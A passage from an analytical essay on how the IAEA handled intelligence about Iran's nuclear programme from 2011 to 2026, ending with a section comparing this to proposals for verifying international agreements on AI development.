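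Two nuclear scientists, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012), soon pointed out a "massive error" in the diagram. Its left-hand axis gave the explosion's power in kilotons per second, so the area under the curve was the total yield. In the diagram's units, this was nearly 2 million kilotons, whereas the largest bomb ever tested yielded 57,000 kilotons.

Albright found that the yield would be around 50 kilotons if the axis showed joules per ten nanoseconds instead. The arithmetic supports him. A kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules, so one kiloton per second is about 42,000 times as much power as one joule per ten nanoseconds, and the two yields differ by roughly the same factor. The curve could therefore represent a 50-kiloton bomb if the axis was mislabeled.

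In the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, diplomats explained the label. One said that the IAEA had noticed the flaw soon after receiving the diagram in 2011. The agency believed that an Iranian scientist, Majid Shahriari, had drawn the diagram and then simplified it for government officials. The agency also had a spreadsheet, apparently his, with data that gave the correct yield. Nobody could ask Shahriari about this, because assassins had killed him in 2010.

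Butt and Dalnoki-Veress thought the diagram was either "slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". The error alone cannot settle which, because either a scientist or a forger could have mislabelled the axis, and correcting the label does not settle it either. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told IPS that he suspected someone had adapted a published graph. An Iranian preparing a presentation could have done this as easily as a foreign intelligence officer.

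Butt argued in Common Dreams (2012) that the spreadsheet did little to authenticate the graph, since someone could have made it from the same data. Examiners would have needed the graph's provenance, which suppliers usually keep secret.

Even an authentic diagram would have shown less than news reports suggested. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress compared its physics to the material in a graduate or advanced undergraduate course. Thielmann argued in *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* that the leakers' stated motive should have made the AP more cautious.

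The leak also put the IAEA in a difficult position. Hibbs reported speculation in Vienna that Israeli or Western officials had released the diagram to obstruct negotiations with Iran. Amano would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had seen it. He had to protect confidential material, but a government that shares a document with the IAEA can still give it to a newspaper. The agency then cannot defend its use of the document, or explain the document's weaknesses, without revealing more of the file.

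### "Intelligence-driven" safeguards

By 2012 governments were also arguing about how the IAEA evaluated all its members. Since the 1990s the agency had assessed each country as a whole, an approach it had called the state-level concept since 2004. Its analysts consider everything they know about a country, including its declarations, inspection results, trade data, satellite images and any tips, then work out how that country could obtain material for a bomb and plan inspections accordingly. Two countries with similar plants can therefore be inspected differently, whereas under the older system the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material largely determined how often inspectors came.

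The IAEA called its approach "information-driven", but Russian diplomats preferred "intelligence-driven", and Iran adopted their phrase. A few days after the graph leaked, Soltanieh told the Board that Western countries were using Iran as a pretext to get inspectors into the national security affairs of developing countries. Member states had already asked Amano for an explanation that September, and he responded with the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). That report raised so many questions that the agency held six technical meetings with governments and produced a longer document, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

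In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, given at an IAEA symposium, the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov (2014) said his government was still worried about the agency's use of outside information. The agency's staff decided which information to trust, and member states had to accept their choice. He warned that interested parties could supply false allegations, and that intelligence services might use inspectors to check their own reports, turning the safeguards department into their "branch". He wanted third parties to provide information officially and openly, and he wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered in its own inspections and defend it in open discussion at the Board.

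The agency's staff had offered assurances in the 2014 document that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the IAEA. The agency would use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and would consider only six state-specific factors, all of them technical. Checking nuclear material would remain at the core of safeguards.

On intelligence, the staff wrote that third-party information was a very small part of what they used. States' accounting reports alone contained about 700,000 entries a year. When third-party information raised a question, the staff first took it to the state concerned. They had found some of this information not credible. They kept safeguards information on a separate computer system that only colleagues who needed the information could use.

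Comparing intelligence to accounting entries understates its influence. The thousand pages on Iran did more to shape the IAEA's view of Iranian weapons work than routine entries about declared uranium could. The agency had rejected some tips, which is more reassuring, though it did not say how many or who had supplied them.

Berdennikov welcomed the assurances, including one that the agency's analysis of how a state might get a bomb would focus on nuclear material rather than weapons design. That focus would not have prevented another file like Iran's, because the staff said in a footnote to the 2014 document that they would still follow up credible signs of nuclear weapons work in any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inform the Board.

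Iran was also an unusual example against the state-level concept. By 2014 the IAEA had introduced tailor-made plans for 53 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol in force and had satisfied the agency that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran met neither condition.

Russia's demand for disclosure would probably have ended much of the sharing, as would Rauf and Kelley's proposal that accusers present their evidence to the Board. Russia's concern about intelligence services using inspectors to check their own reports is harder to dismiss, because a supplier can learn from the IAEA's reports to the Board whether its tip was right.

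### A flawed design for Iran

In January 2015 the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer whom a jury convicted of leaking secrets, gave critics of the Iran file new evidence that intelligence agencies did fabricate nuclear documents. The exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2015) include CIA cables from 1997 and 1998 about a plan to deceive Iran. A Russian engineer working for the CIA, code-named Merlin, was to offer Iran the design of a Russian firing set, the electrical device that fires a nuclear weapon's detonators. An American laboratory had hidden many faults in the design. The CIA hoped these would send Iranian scientists "down blind alleys, wasting their time and money".

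The CIA first tested the design on another team of laboratory experts, who had more than 200 years of combined experience and did not know about the faults. After three months they got a version to work on a laboratory bench, although the CIA believed it would still fail in a weapon. The experts never suspected sabotage and thought the design was a real Russian one.

The CIA passed the altered blueprints to Iran in February 2000, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA May Review Intelligence on Iran Case*, which carried a Bloomberg report. Two Western diplomats expected the IAEA to review some of its intelligence as a result. Jenkins, the former British ambassador, warned that an intelligence agency could plant a "smoking gun" in Iran for inspectors to find. An IAEA spokesman replied that the IAEA thoroughly assessed the information it received.

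The CIA's target was Iran's own weapons research, which the agency evidently believed existed. The cables do not show that it gave false documents to the IAEA or wanted inspectors to find the blueprint. But such an operation could mislead inspectors even if nobody intended it to. If they had found the blueprint in Tehran, they could have shown that Iran possessed it and still been wrong about where it came from and why Iran had it.

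The IAEA had relied partly on outside experts to review the warhead drawings in the Iran file. But the CIA's laboratory test showed that experienced specialists could study a deliberately altered design for months and still think it authentic. Technical review can expose a careless forger, but it is much less reliable against one with a weapons laboratory. The IAEA did not mention the CIA operation in its final assessment.

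### The final assessment

Diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme set the timetable for finishing the inquiry. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran reached a nuclear agreement with six major powers, Amano and Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a "road-map" for settling the questions about past weapons work. Under its schedule, which both sides kept, Iran had until 15 August to explain itself in writing, meetings and visits would end by 15 October, and Amano would give the Board his final assessment by 15 December.

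The IAEA assessed that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It concluded that some activities continued after 2003, but without coordination. These included computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009, although the IAEA described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. It had "no credible indications" of any such work after 2009.

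It also assessed that Iran had carried out feasibility and scientific studies and acquired some of the relevant skills, but had gone no further. The agency had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material for this work.

These phrases express different degrees of confidence. The IAEA wrote that it had "verified" the existence of two workshops named in the alleged studies documents, because inspectors had visited them in October 2015 and found that they matched the descriptions. It used "assesses" for judgements based on all the evidence, including intelligence it could not fully confirm. "No credible indications" means that the agency had seen no evidence it found credible, which is weaker than saying that the work had stopped. The agency had received no new information since 2011 on preparations for a nuclear test or on the warhead's firing system.

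Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisations but denied that they had formed a weapons programme. It said it had developed its fast detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 listed five accidents as evidence. The IAEA found that these accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and had nothing to do with it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. It refused to discuss its computer models of high explosives because of their conventional military uses.

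Parts of the case against Iran had weakened since 2011. The IAEA now judged that the green salt process was technically flawed and much poorer than what Iran already had in its civilian programme. This judgement supported part of Porter's criticism. The agency also downgraded one piece of evidence for a neutron source, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction. It found no sign that Iran had used the 15-page document on casting uranium metal. In 2011 it had measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at an Iranian laboratory than the operator had declared, but it now judged that the difference was within measurement error.

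The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment on 15 December 2015 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*) and closed its consideration of the matter.

### Was the intelligence right, or was the file inconvenient?

The IAEA's 2015 assessment supported the main claim in the intelligence file, that Iran had a structured programme before the end of 2003. In 2011 the agency had said only that the information indicated this. By 2015 Iran had confirmed many of the organisational details, and the two workshops existed as described. But their existence did not prove what was made in them, and a well-informed forger could have used the names of real workshops. The agency still depended on the original suppliers of the intelligence for much of its evidence about the warhead.

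Politics probably also helped to close the file. Amano and Salehi fixed the deadline when Iran had answered only some of the questions about weapons work, and Bloomberg had reported that the IAEA's findings might affect whether sanctions ended. In October, before Amano had finished, Iran's envoy said that the agency could close the dossier "once and for all", according to *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015), from the Iranian news agency Tasnim. The Board then closed the file without an explanation for Parchin or a full account of the modelling. Tasnim's *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program* presented the result as an acquittal. It reported that the IAEA had no credible indications of suspicious work, but the IAEA had said this only about the years after 2009.

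Both explanations are probably right. The nuclear agreement gave governments a reason to stop asking about the past, and they decided to accept that some questions would stay open. But there is little sign that the agreement softened what the IAEA told them. The agency rejected Iran's account of Parchin and concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort, which Iran still denied. It would hardly have done so if it had been trying to please Iran.

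## From the Iranian nuclear archive to war, 2018–2026

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in the Shorabad district of Tehran on the night of 31 January 2018, two years after the Board of Governors closed its file on Iran's past weapons work. Its agents spent six and a half hours cutting open safes with torches and left before dawn with 55,000 pages of documents and 183 compact discs that held another 55,000 files. This account comes from *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the theft on 30 April.

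The archive gave the IAEA new evidence on questions it had left open in 2015. But the evidence came from Israel, an enemy of Iran that bombed the country in 2025.

### What Israel took

In January 2019 Israeli intelligence officials briefed six researchers from Harvard University, who published their impressions three months later in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019). The researchers acknowledged that they could check little. They saw copies of some documents and photographs and a few originals, and none of them read Persian or had experience in authenticating documents. They still found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing, because of its scope and detail and because it fitted what was already public. The fit is the weaker reason, since a forger could have read the same public reports. American and British intelligence officials also considered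 the files genuine, according to FDD. Iran called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave sensitive papers in a random warehouse.

If the files are genuine, Iran had gone much further than the IAEA concluded in its 2015 final assessment. It had a budgeted plan to build five nuclear weapons of ten kilotons each and to test one underground. By late 2003, when its leaders halted most of the work, it had finished a design and was preparing to make parts, although it had hardly any centrifuges to produce the uranium. The archive also contained many photographs of a large explosives chamber at Parchin, whose existence Kelley had doubted.

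The archive did not solve the problem of selection. Israeli officials told Arnold and the rest of the Harvard group that Israel had taken about a fifth of the archive, and the group could not judge whether other papers pointed towards Iran's innocence. Iran could not easily produce such papers, because it denied that the archive was real.

### How the IAEA received and tested it

Israel gave the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France complete copies of what it had taken. This was more than the agency had received with the 2005 file. With the whole collection, analysts could look for contradictions themselves instead of relying on pages Israel had selected.

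The handover still took months. Some of the files contained weapon designs, which the IAEA could not show to most of its staff without spreading the knowledge it exists to contain. Israel and the agency agreed that only people with suitable clearances from states with nuclear weapons would see those parts. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that only people from a handful of countries could check the most incriminating pages, and Iran regarded at least two of those countries as hostile.

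The IAEA compared the archive's contents with its other information, looking for points it could corroborate, but did not publicly endorse the archive. Some member states argued that it should not pursue the matter, because the Board had ended its consideration of the issue in 2015. Arnold and colleagues replied that the Board's decision on the old questions had not removed the agency's duty to follow up new signs of undeclared nuclear material.

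Uranium was therefore central to both the legal question and the evidence. Most of the archive, like the earlier file, described work that leaves little for an inspector to measure. But if Iran had handled uranium at an undeclared site, it had broken its safeguards agreement, and the uranium might have left traces.

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material. In its February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency says it gave Iran detailed information on the reasons for its questions. Iran says it received no such detail. The agency then asked to visit the locations under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was again applying voluntarily, from January 2016 until February 2021. Unlike in North Korea, the agency therefore did not have to request a special inspection.

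### Turquzabad

The first visit was to an open-air storage yard in Turquzabad, another district of Tehran. Netanyahu had named it in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2018. He said Iran kept equipment and material from its weapons programme there, and that in August it had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material and spread it around Tehran to hide the evidence.

Commercial satellite images showed the IAEA that workers were scraping and landscaping the ground from early November. Its inspectors took samples in February 2019, more than four months after the speech. By then the containers in the yard were gone.

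The samples nevertheless contained several kinds of uranium particle that could only have come from human processing. Some were natural uranium, some were slightly depleted, and some were slightly enriched and contained detectable uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and barely exists in nature. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both.

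The agency could now defend its case without vouching for Israel. Its own inspectors had taken the samples, and Iran had declared no nuclear work at the yard, so Iran had to explain the particles whether or not anyone trusted Netanyahu. But particles cannot show how much material the containers had held, so Netanyahu's figure of 15 kilograms still depends on Israel's word, as does his claim that Iran scattered the material around the city.

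Iran's explanations were weak. It described the yard as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, tyres and scrap, and said that a tenant had altered the ground at the landlord's request before handing the property back. In June 2023 it said it had exhausted its efforts to find the origin of the particles. By 2025 it was blaming sabotage. A saboteur would have had to plant several types of uranium in the yard and more at a second site. According to Iran's summary of the IAEA's findings, some of the particles had the same signature as material from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. A foreign intelligence service with the right samples could conceivably have planted them, but in June 2025 Iran was still offering to supply documents supporting its sabotage claim "in due course".

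Publicity probably deprived the inspectors of better evidence. Arnold and colleagues report that Iran removed a large amount of material from the yard in the months after Netanyahu's April announcement, before he named the place. Iranian officials presumably guessed that Israel, having found the archive, might also know about the yard. If Israel had told the IAEA about the yard before announcing anything, inspectors might have found full containers and measured their contents. Instead the agency found only traces, and it believes that Iran moved some of the containers away intact to a place inspectors still cannot identify.

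This argument has a limit, because the guards at Shorabad would have discovered the burglary the next morning. Iran therefore had reason to worry about its other hiding places from February 2018, even without a press conference. Publicity also made it harder for the IAEA to ignore the claim. FDD still thought the agency was too slow, and suspected it of avoiding evidence that might endanger the 2015 nuclear agreement. But most of the damage was done by September. By October the containers were already gone, though a visit to the yard that month might have prevented some of the scraping.

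### Three older sites

Iran at first blocked visits to two other locations, according to Fortune (2025). It admitted inspectors in August 2020, after the Board passed a resolution that June calling on it to cooperate.

The IAEA believes that Iran ran a pilot plant at Varamin from 1999 to 2003 to mill and convert uranium ore, and that it made small amounts of uranium tetrafluoride there, the "green salt" described in the file that the agency received in 2005. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples from the site still contained man-made uranium particles consistent with uranium conversion. Iran said that the plant had extracted sodium sulphate. The agency found no trace of sodium sulphate, but Iran said this did not prove that the extraction had never taken place.

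Porter had taken the technical mistakes in the green salt papers as a sign of forgery. The samples from Varamin make it much more likely that Iran had a secret conversion project of the kind the papers described, though they cannot show that the papers were authentic.

The site that the IAEA calls Marivan was a testing ground for explosives. According to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency believes that Iran carried out four tests there in 2003 with full-scale hemispheres of explosive for an implosion bomb. Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished. Iran said its experts had used the area to destroy old munitions. In 2023 it offered a possible explanation for the particles, and the agency stopped investigating them.

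Iran says the bunker is at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town of Marivan. Kelley had taken the IAEA's refusal of earlier invitations to Marivan as a sign that the agency had little confidence in its information. If those invitations were to the town or the area around it, a visit would have proved nothing about the testing ground.

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, was the hardest site to test because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004, and the IAEA thought further sampling would be pointless. The agency still assessed that people there had drilled a disc of uranium metal to make flakes, which they processed chemically. Albright and colleagues explain that the flakes were for a bomb's neutron source.

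The agency found some support for this by accounting for nuclear material, its oldest method. The Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory had made uranium metal in the 1990s, and in 2015 the IAEA had attributed a shortfall in the laboratory's uranium to measurement error. In 2022 Iran dissolved the laboratory's metal and waste at another plant, where inspectors could measure them again. By May 2024 the IAEA had concluded that some uranium was missing and that measurement error could not explain it. Iran called the result incorrect. The missing uranium could have supplied the work at Lavisan-Shian, but the accounts cannot show where it went.

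The strength of the evidence therefore varied by site. At Turquzabad and Varamin, the agency itself had found undeclared uranium. It had also found particles at Marivan, but its description of the explosive tests there relied partly on photographs from another government. At Lavisan-Shian it had no samples and depended on outside information and the gap in the accounts. The IAEA used "no longer outstanding" for both Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, which meant that it had stopped asking, not that it had accepted Iran's answers.

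### The report, the resolution and the attack

Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. In the last, it asked Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had become director general in 2019, for a comprehensive assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The assessment was based on "all safeguards-relevant information available", a phrase broad enough to cover samples, satellite images and intelligence.

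The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had stored what was left of it at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It reported no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme in 2025. But it was seriously concerned about Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is technically close to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

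On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against (Murphy 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA 2025), based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. As with North Korea in 1993, governments could therefore vote for the finding without ruling on the secret evidence. The Board put off the formal report to the Security Council and stressed its support for talks between Iran and the United States.

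The same day, Iran responded that it had ordered a new enrichment plant "at a secure location", according to Iran International. Iran also declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. On 22 June the United States joined in and struck three nuclear facilities.

Israel cannot have planned a 12-day campaign against sites all over Iran in the one night between the Board's vote and the attack, so its preparations must have begun well before the Board met. The agency's findings also gave little reason for an urgent attack, because they mostly concerned work that had ended two decades earlier. The 60 per cent uranium was more pressing, but governments had known about it from routine inspections for years. The resolution may have influenced the date of the attack or made it easier to defend abroad, but the timing alone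 cannot show that it did either.

### Iran's charges against the agency

Iran had replied to Grossi's report on 3 June in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the agency's main conclusions were "entirely derived" from Israeli claims and that Israel had fabricated the data. Israel had killed Iranian scientists and sabotaged Iranian plants, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was the only state in the region with nuclear weapons. In Iran's view, a fair inspectorate would not accept evidence from such a source.

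"Entirely" is wrong, because Israel did not supply the samples from Turquzabad and Varamin or the measurements of the laboratory's uranium. The charge is stronger for Marivan, where Iran questioned the authenticity of photographs of alleged neutron detectors, and for Lavisan-Shian, where there was nothing left to sample. Israel's motives were a good reason for the IAEA to check the information Israel supplied, but they did not change the evidence of uranium at Turquzabad.

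Iran also complained that it had first learned of several accusations from the report itself, including the claims about neutron sources and about cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin. If so, the agency should have put them to Iran before publishing. Cooperation was already poor, and the IAEA had recorded no progress on either of the two open sites in the months before February 2025. This makes the omission easier to understand, but an accused state should still be able to answer a new allegation before the Board reads it.

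The more damaging charge was that information flowed from the IAEA to Israel. In June 2025 Iranian state media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. They said the documents showed close coordination between Grossi and Israeli officials, and that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed.

Letters between Grossi and Israeli diplomats would prove little, because Israel belongs to the IAEA and Grossi, as its director general, regularly corresponds with member states. Passing on scientists' names would be a serious breach of the agency's rules. But Israel needed the IAEA for names less than Iran's charge implies, since the archive contained minutes of officials' meetings and at least one scientist's own notes. The killing of a scientist whom inspectors had met is therefore not evidence that they identified him. The published material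 does not establish that the agency passed names to Israel, though Iran has obvious reasons to fear it.

There is more evidence of leaks to Iran. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained its highly confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. The Iranian mission called one passage of Grossi's report slander, apparently the one about this evidence. Israeli officials, describing the archive, had told the Harvard researchers that Iran had sometimes known in advance which sites inspectors would ask to see. Such leaks let the accused state prepare its answers and clean up a site, and they may also expose the supplier's source. Governments deciding whether to trust the IAEA with intelligence had at least as much reason to worry about Iranian access to its files as Iran had to worry about Israeli access.

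Iran had also tried to control who carried out inspections. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which the safeguards agreement formally allows. Iran later said it did so because it could not fully trust inspectors from the three European states that were pressing for resolutions against it. The IAEA said the loss of these inspectors seriously affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants, where experience matters most.

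### Lost access

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, for their own safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no state could suspend its safeguards agreement, and on 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

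In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to verify what was inside. Iran did not agree and answered that the tunnels had been under "illegal military attacks". Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

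From then on inspectors visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report of 4 June, describes a visit there at the start of that month. Inspectors returned in September. Neither a memorandum between the United States and Iran in June nor a new Board resolution on 10 June gave them access to the bombed plants. According to the IAEA, the resolution repeated the Board's finding of non-compliance and passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

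The largest gap in the agency's knowledge concerns Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it estimates was 440.9 kilograms when the first attack began. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. They also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attack. Diplomats told Reuters that they thought it was in the tunnels (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

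In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the Board that there was no technical obstacle to a visit (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

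### Why a bombed state might keep inspectors out

Before June 2025, Iran's main risk in admitting inspectors was that they would find something and the Board would act on it. The bombing added the risk that inspections would help a government plan another attack, since anyone who inspected the damaged plants would learn which equipment had survived and where the uranium was. Iraq had a similar reason for distrust after Operation Desert Fox in 1998, but its fear was that inspectors had secretly helped to choose targets, whereas in Iran even honest inspectors doing their ordinary work could produce information useful to an attacker.

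Confidentiality rules give limited protection against this. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium in his regular reports. The United States sits on the Board, so it could learn where the uranium was from a report it was entitled to read. A one-way rule like UNMOVIC's would not have helped either, because it covers only private reports to a supplier.

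Iran has made roughly this argument. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The Associated Press reported that in November Iran cited the American president's public threats against its nuclear facilities and an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran wanted assurance that nobody would disclose or exploit what inspectors learned. It said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

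Uncertainty about the uranium may also be useful to Iran. Its enemies cannot be sure of destroying the material if they don't know where it is, and Iran can offer to reveal its location in negotiations. But the uncertainty gives them a reason to attack again, because they cannot rule out that Iran is turning the uranium into weapons. Inspectors could reassure them about this only by finding the material.

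Fear of attack does not fully explain Iran's conduct. Iran demolished buildings at Varamin and cleared the yard at Turquzabad long before anyone bombed its nuclear plants. It has also kept inspectors away from sites whose locations are well known, such as the Tehran research reactor. A visit there would give an attacker very little help with targeting, so refusing it looks more like bargaining or protest than self-protection.

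In its November report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. Inspectors could begin at the declared facilities that were not damaged in the June 2025 attacks, and leave the hidden uranium until Iran had some assurance against another attack. If Iran refused even that, its security argument would be much harder to believe.

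## What proposals for monitoring AI say about intelligence, 2023–2026

The IAEA had inspectors, laboratories and legal rights of access when its dispute with Iran began, but nothing similar exists for AI. Krawec (2026) noted in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that AI had no international regulatory body. Governments had still not created one by December 2026.

Governments are at least discussing common rules. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government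 will seek the deal before it introduces an AI law at home. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

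Incident reports and safety checks cover only work that a developer admits to doing, so they would not find a programme that a government had hidden. Intelligence filled that gap in Iraq and Iran. Since 2023 researchers have written several proposals for checking compliance with a stricter agreement, usually one that limits the training of the most powerful models. Most include a role for intelligence agencies, but they are less clear about who would decide whether the agencies were right.

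### Who would supply the intelligence

Proposals for monitoring AI started from the nuclear practice, in which intelligence agencies voluntarily gave tips to inspectors. Baker found that no nuclear arms control treaty required these agencies to share anything, and that sharing was informal and inconsistent. His own ideas for AI relied mainly on mechanisms in the chips that would let inspectors check how someone had used the chips.

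In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more specific about what intelligence agencies could do. They asked how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance, and listed methods including satellite photography, informants, intercepted communications and financial records. They judged that several of these could be ready for use within a year with strong political support, but said they had little confidence in such estimates.

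In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues made national intelligence one of six largely independent layers of verification. They would leave espionage to states, which have had decades to build up their agencies. An international body with its own spies would expose every member to a new intelligence service. A country with weak agencies could rely on other countries' stronger ones. It might trust the United States to catch China cheating, because this would serve American interests, and trust China to catch the United States.

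Relying on two powers' intelligence to detect violations could work as long as the powers are rivals and both want the agreement to hold. But either might overlook a friendly state's programme, or the two might quietly tolerate some of each other's cheating. Weaker countries would learn of a violation only when a stronger one chose to reveal it, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues concede that third parties would find intelligence hard to verify.

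In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The institute, an American group, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under the treaty, a technical body would rely mainly on its member governments for intelligence. The researchers thought the body didn't need its own spies, because governments would already have strong reasons to watch one another. Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1972.

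In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses of this kind, all in treaties between two countries. Including the promise in a treaty among many countries would therefore be new, and countries without satellites would get little in return.

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asked whether each could have an AI equivalent. The agency draws partly on information that states volunteer about other states, but for AI Krawec recommends open sources, voluntary disclosures, and measurements or inspections by third parties. Secret tips about another country have no obvious place among these. The most practical suggestion is a public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping information on AI hardware, which independent researchers could run without any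 government's permission. It would avoid arguments over secret sources and give inspectors something to check tips against, but it would miss whatever a government kept out of public view.

### Who would judge a tip, and what would follow

Baker warned that satellite images can be ambiguous and that documents from an intelligence agency might be fake. He valued the right to inspect nearly any location because it lets inspectors resolve these doubts with evidence that other governments will believe. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, each government would mostly judge for itself whether the other was complying. Their report does not cover how to respond to a violation.

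Baker, Kulp and colleagues leave open whether governments should check each other or use a third party. An inspected state could more easily trust a third party not to steal its secrets, but the third party would lack the major powers' intelligence unless they shared it. Krawec proposes that analysts compare different kinds of information, as the IAEA does, and would leave compulsory reporting to a central body that governments have not yet created.

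The draft treaty has the most detailed procedure. A government could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, or the technical body's analysis could prompt one. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus whether to inspect. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search departing vehicles. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

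The consensus rule would let either power block an inspection on its own territory. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse a challenge inspection. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states do not request one when a great power protects the violator, so a right to inspect is not enough. They suggest that unusual readings from a monitoring network should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The network would monitor electricity grids and chip exports as well as declared computers, which gives it some chance of detecting a hidden site.

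The draft would probably deter suppliers of intelligence, because the technical body would pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. UNMOVIC's one-way rule was meant to prevent this kind of private reporting. If Japan told the body about a secret Chinese data centre, China would be entitled to see the tip. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's promises to protect state secrets and the identities of whistleblowers. A careful supplier would take its tip to the United States instead, and the technical body would see only what the Americans chose to pass on.

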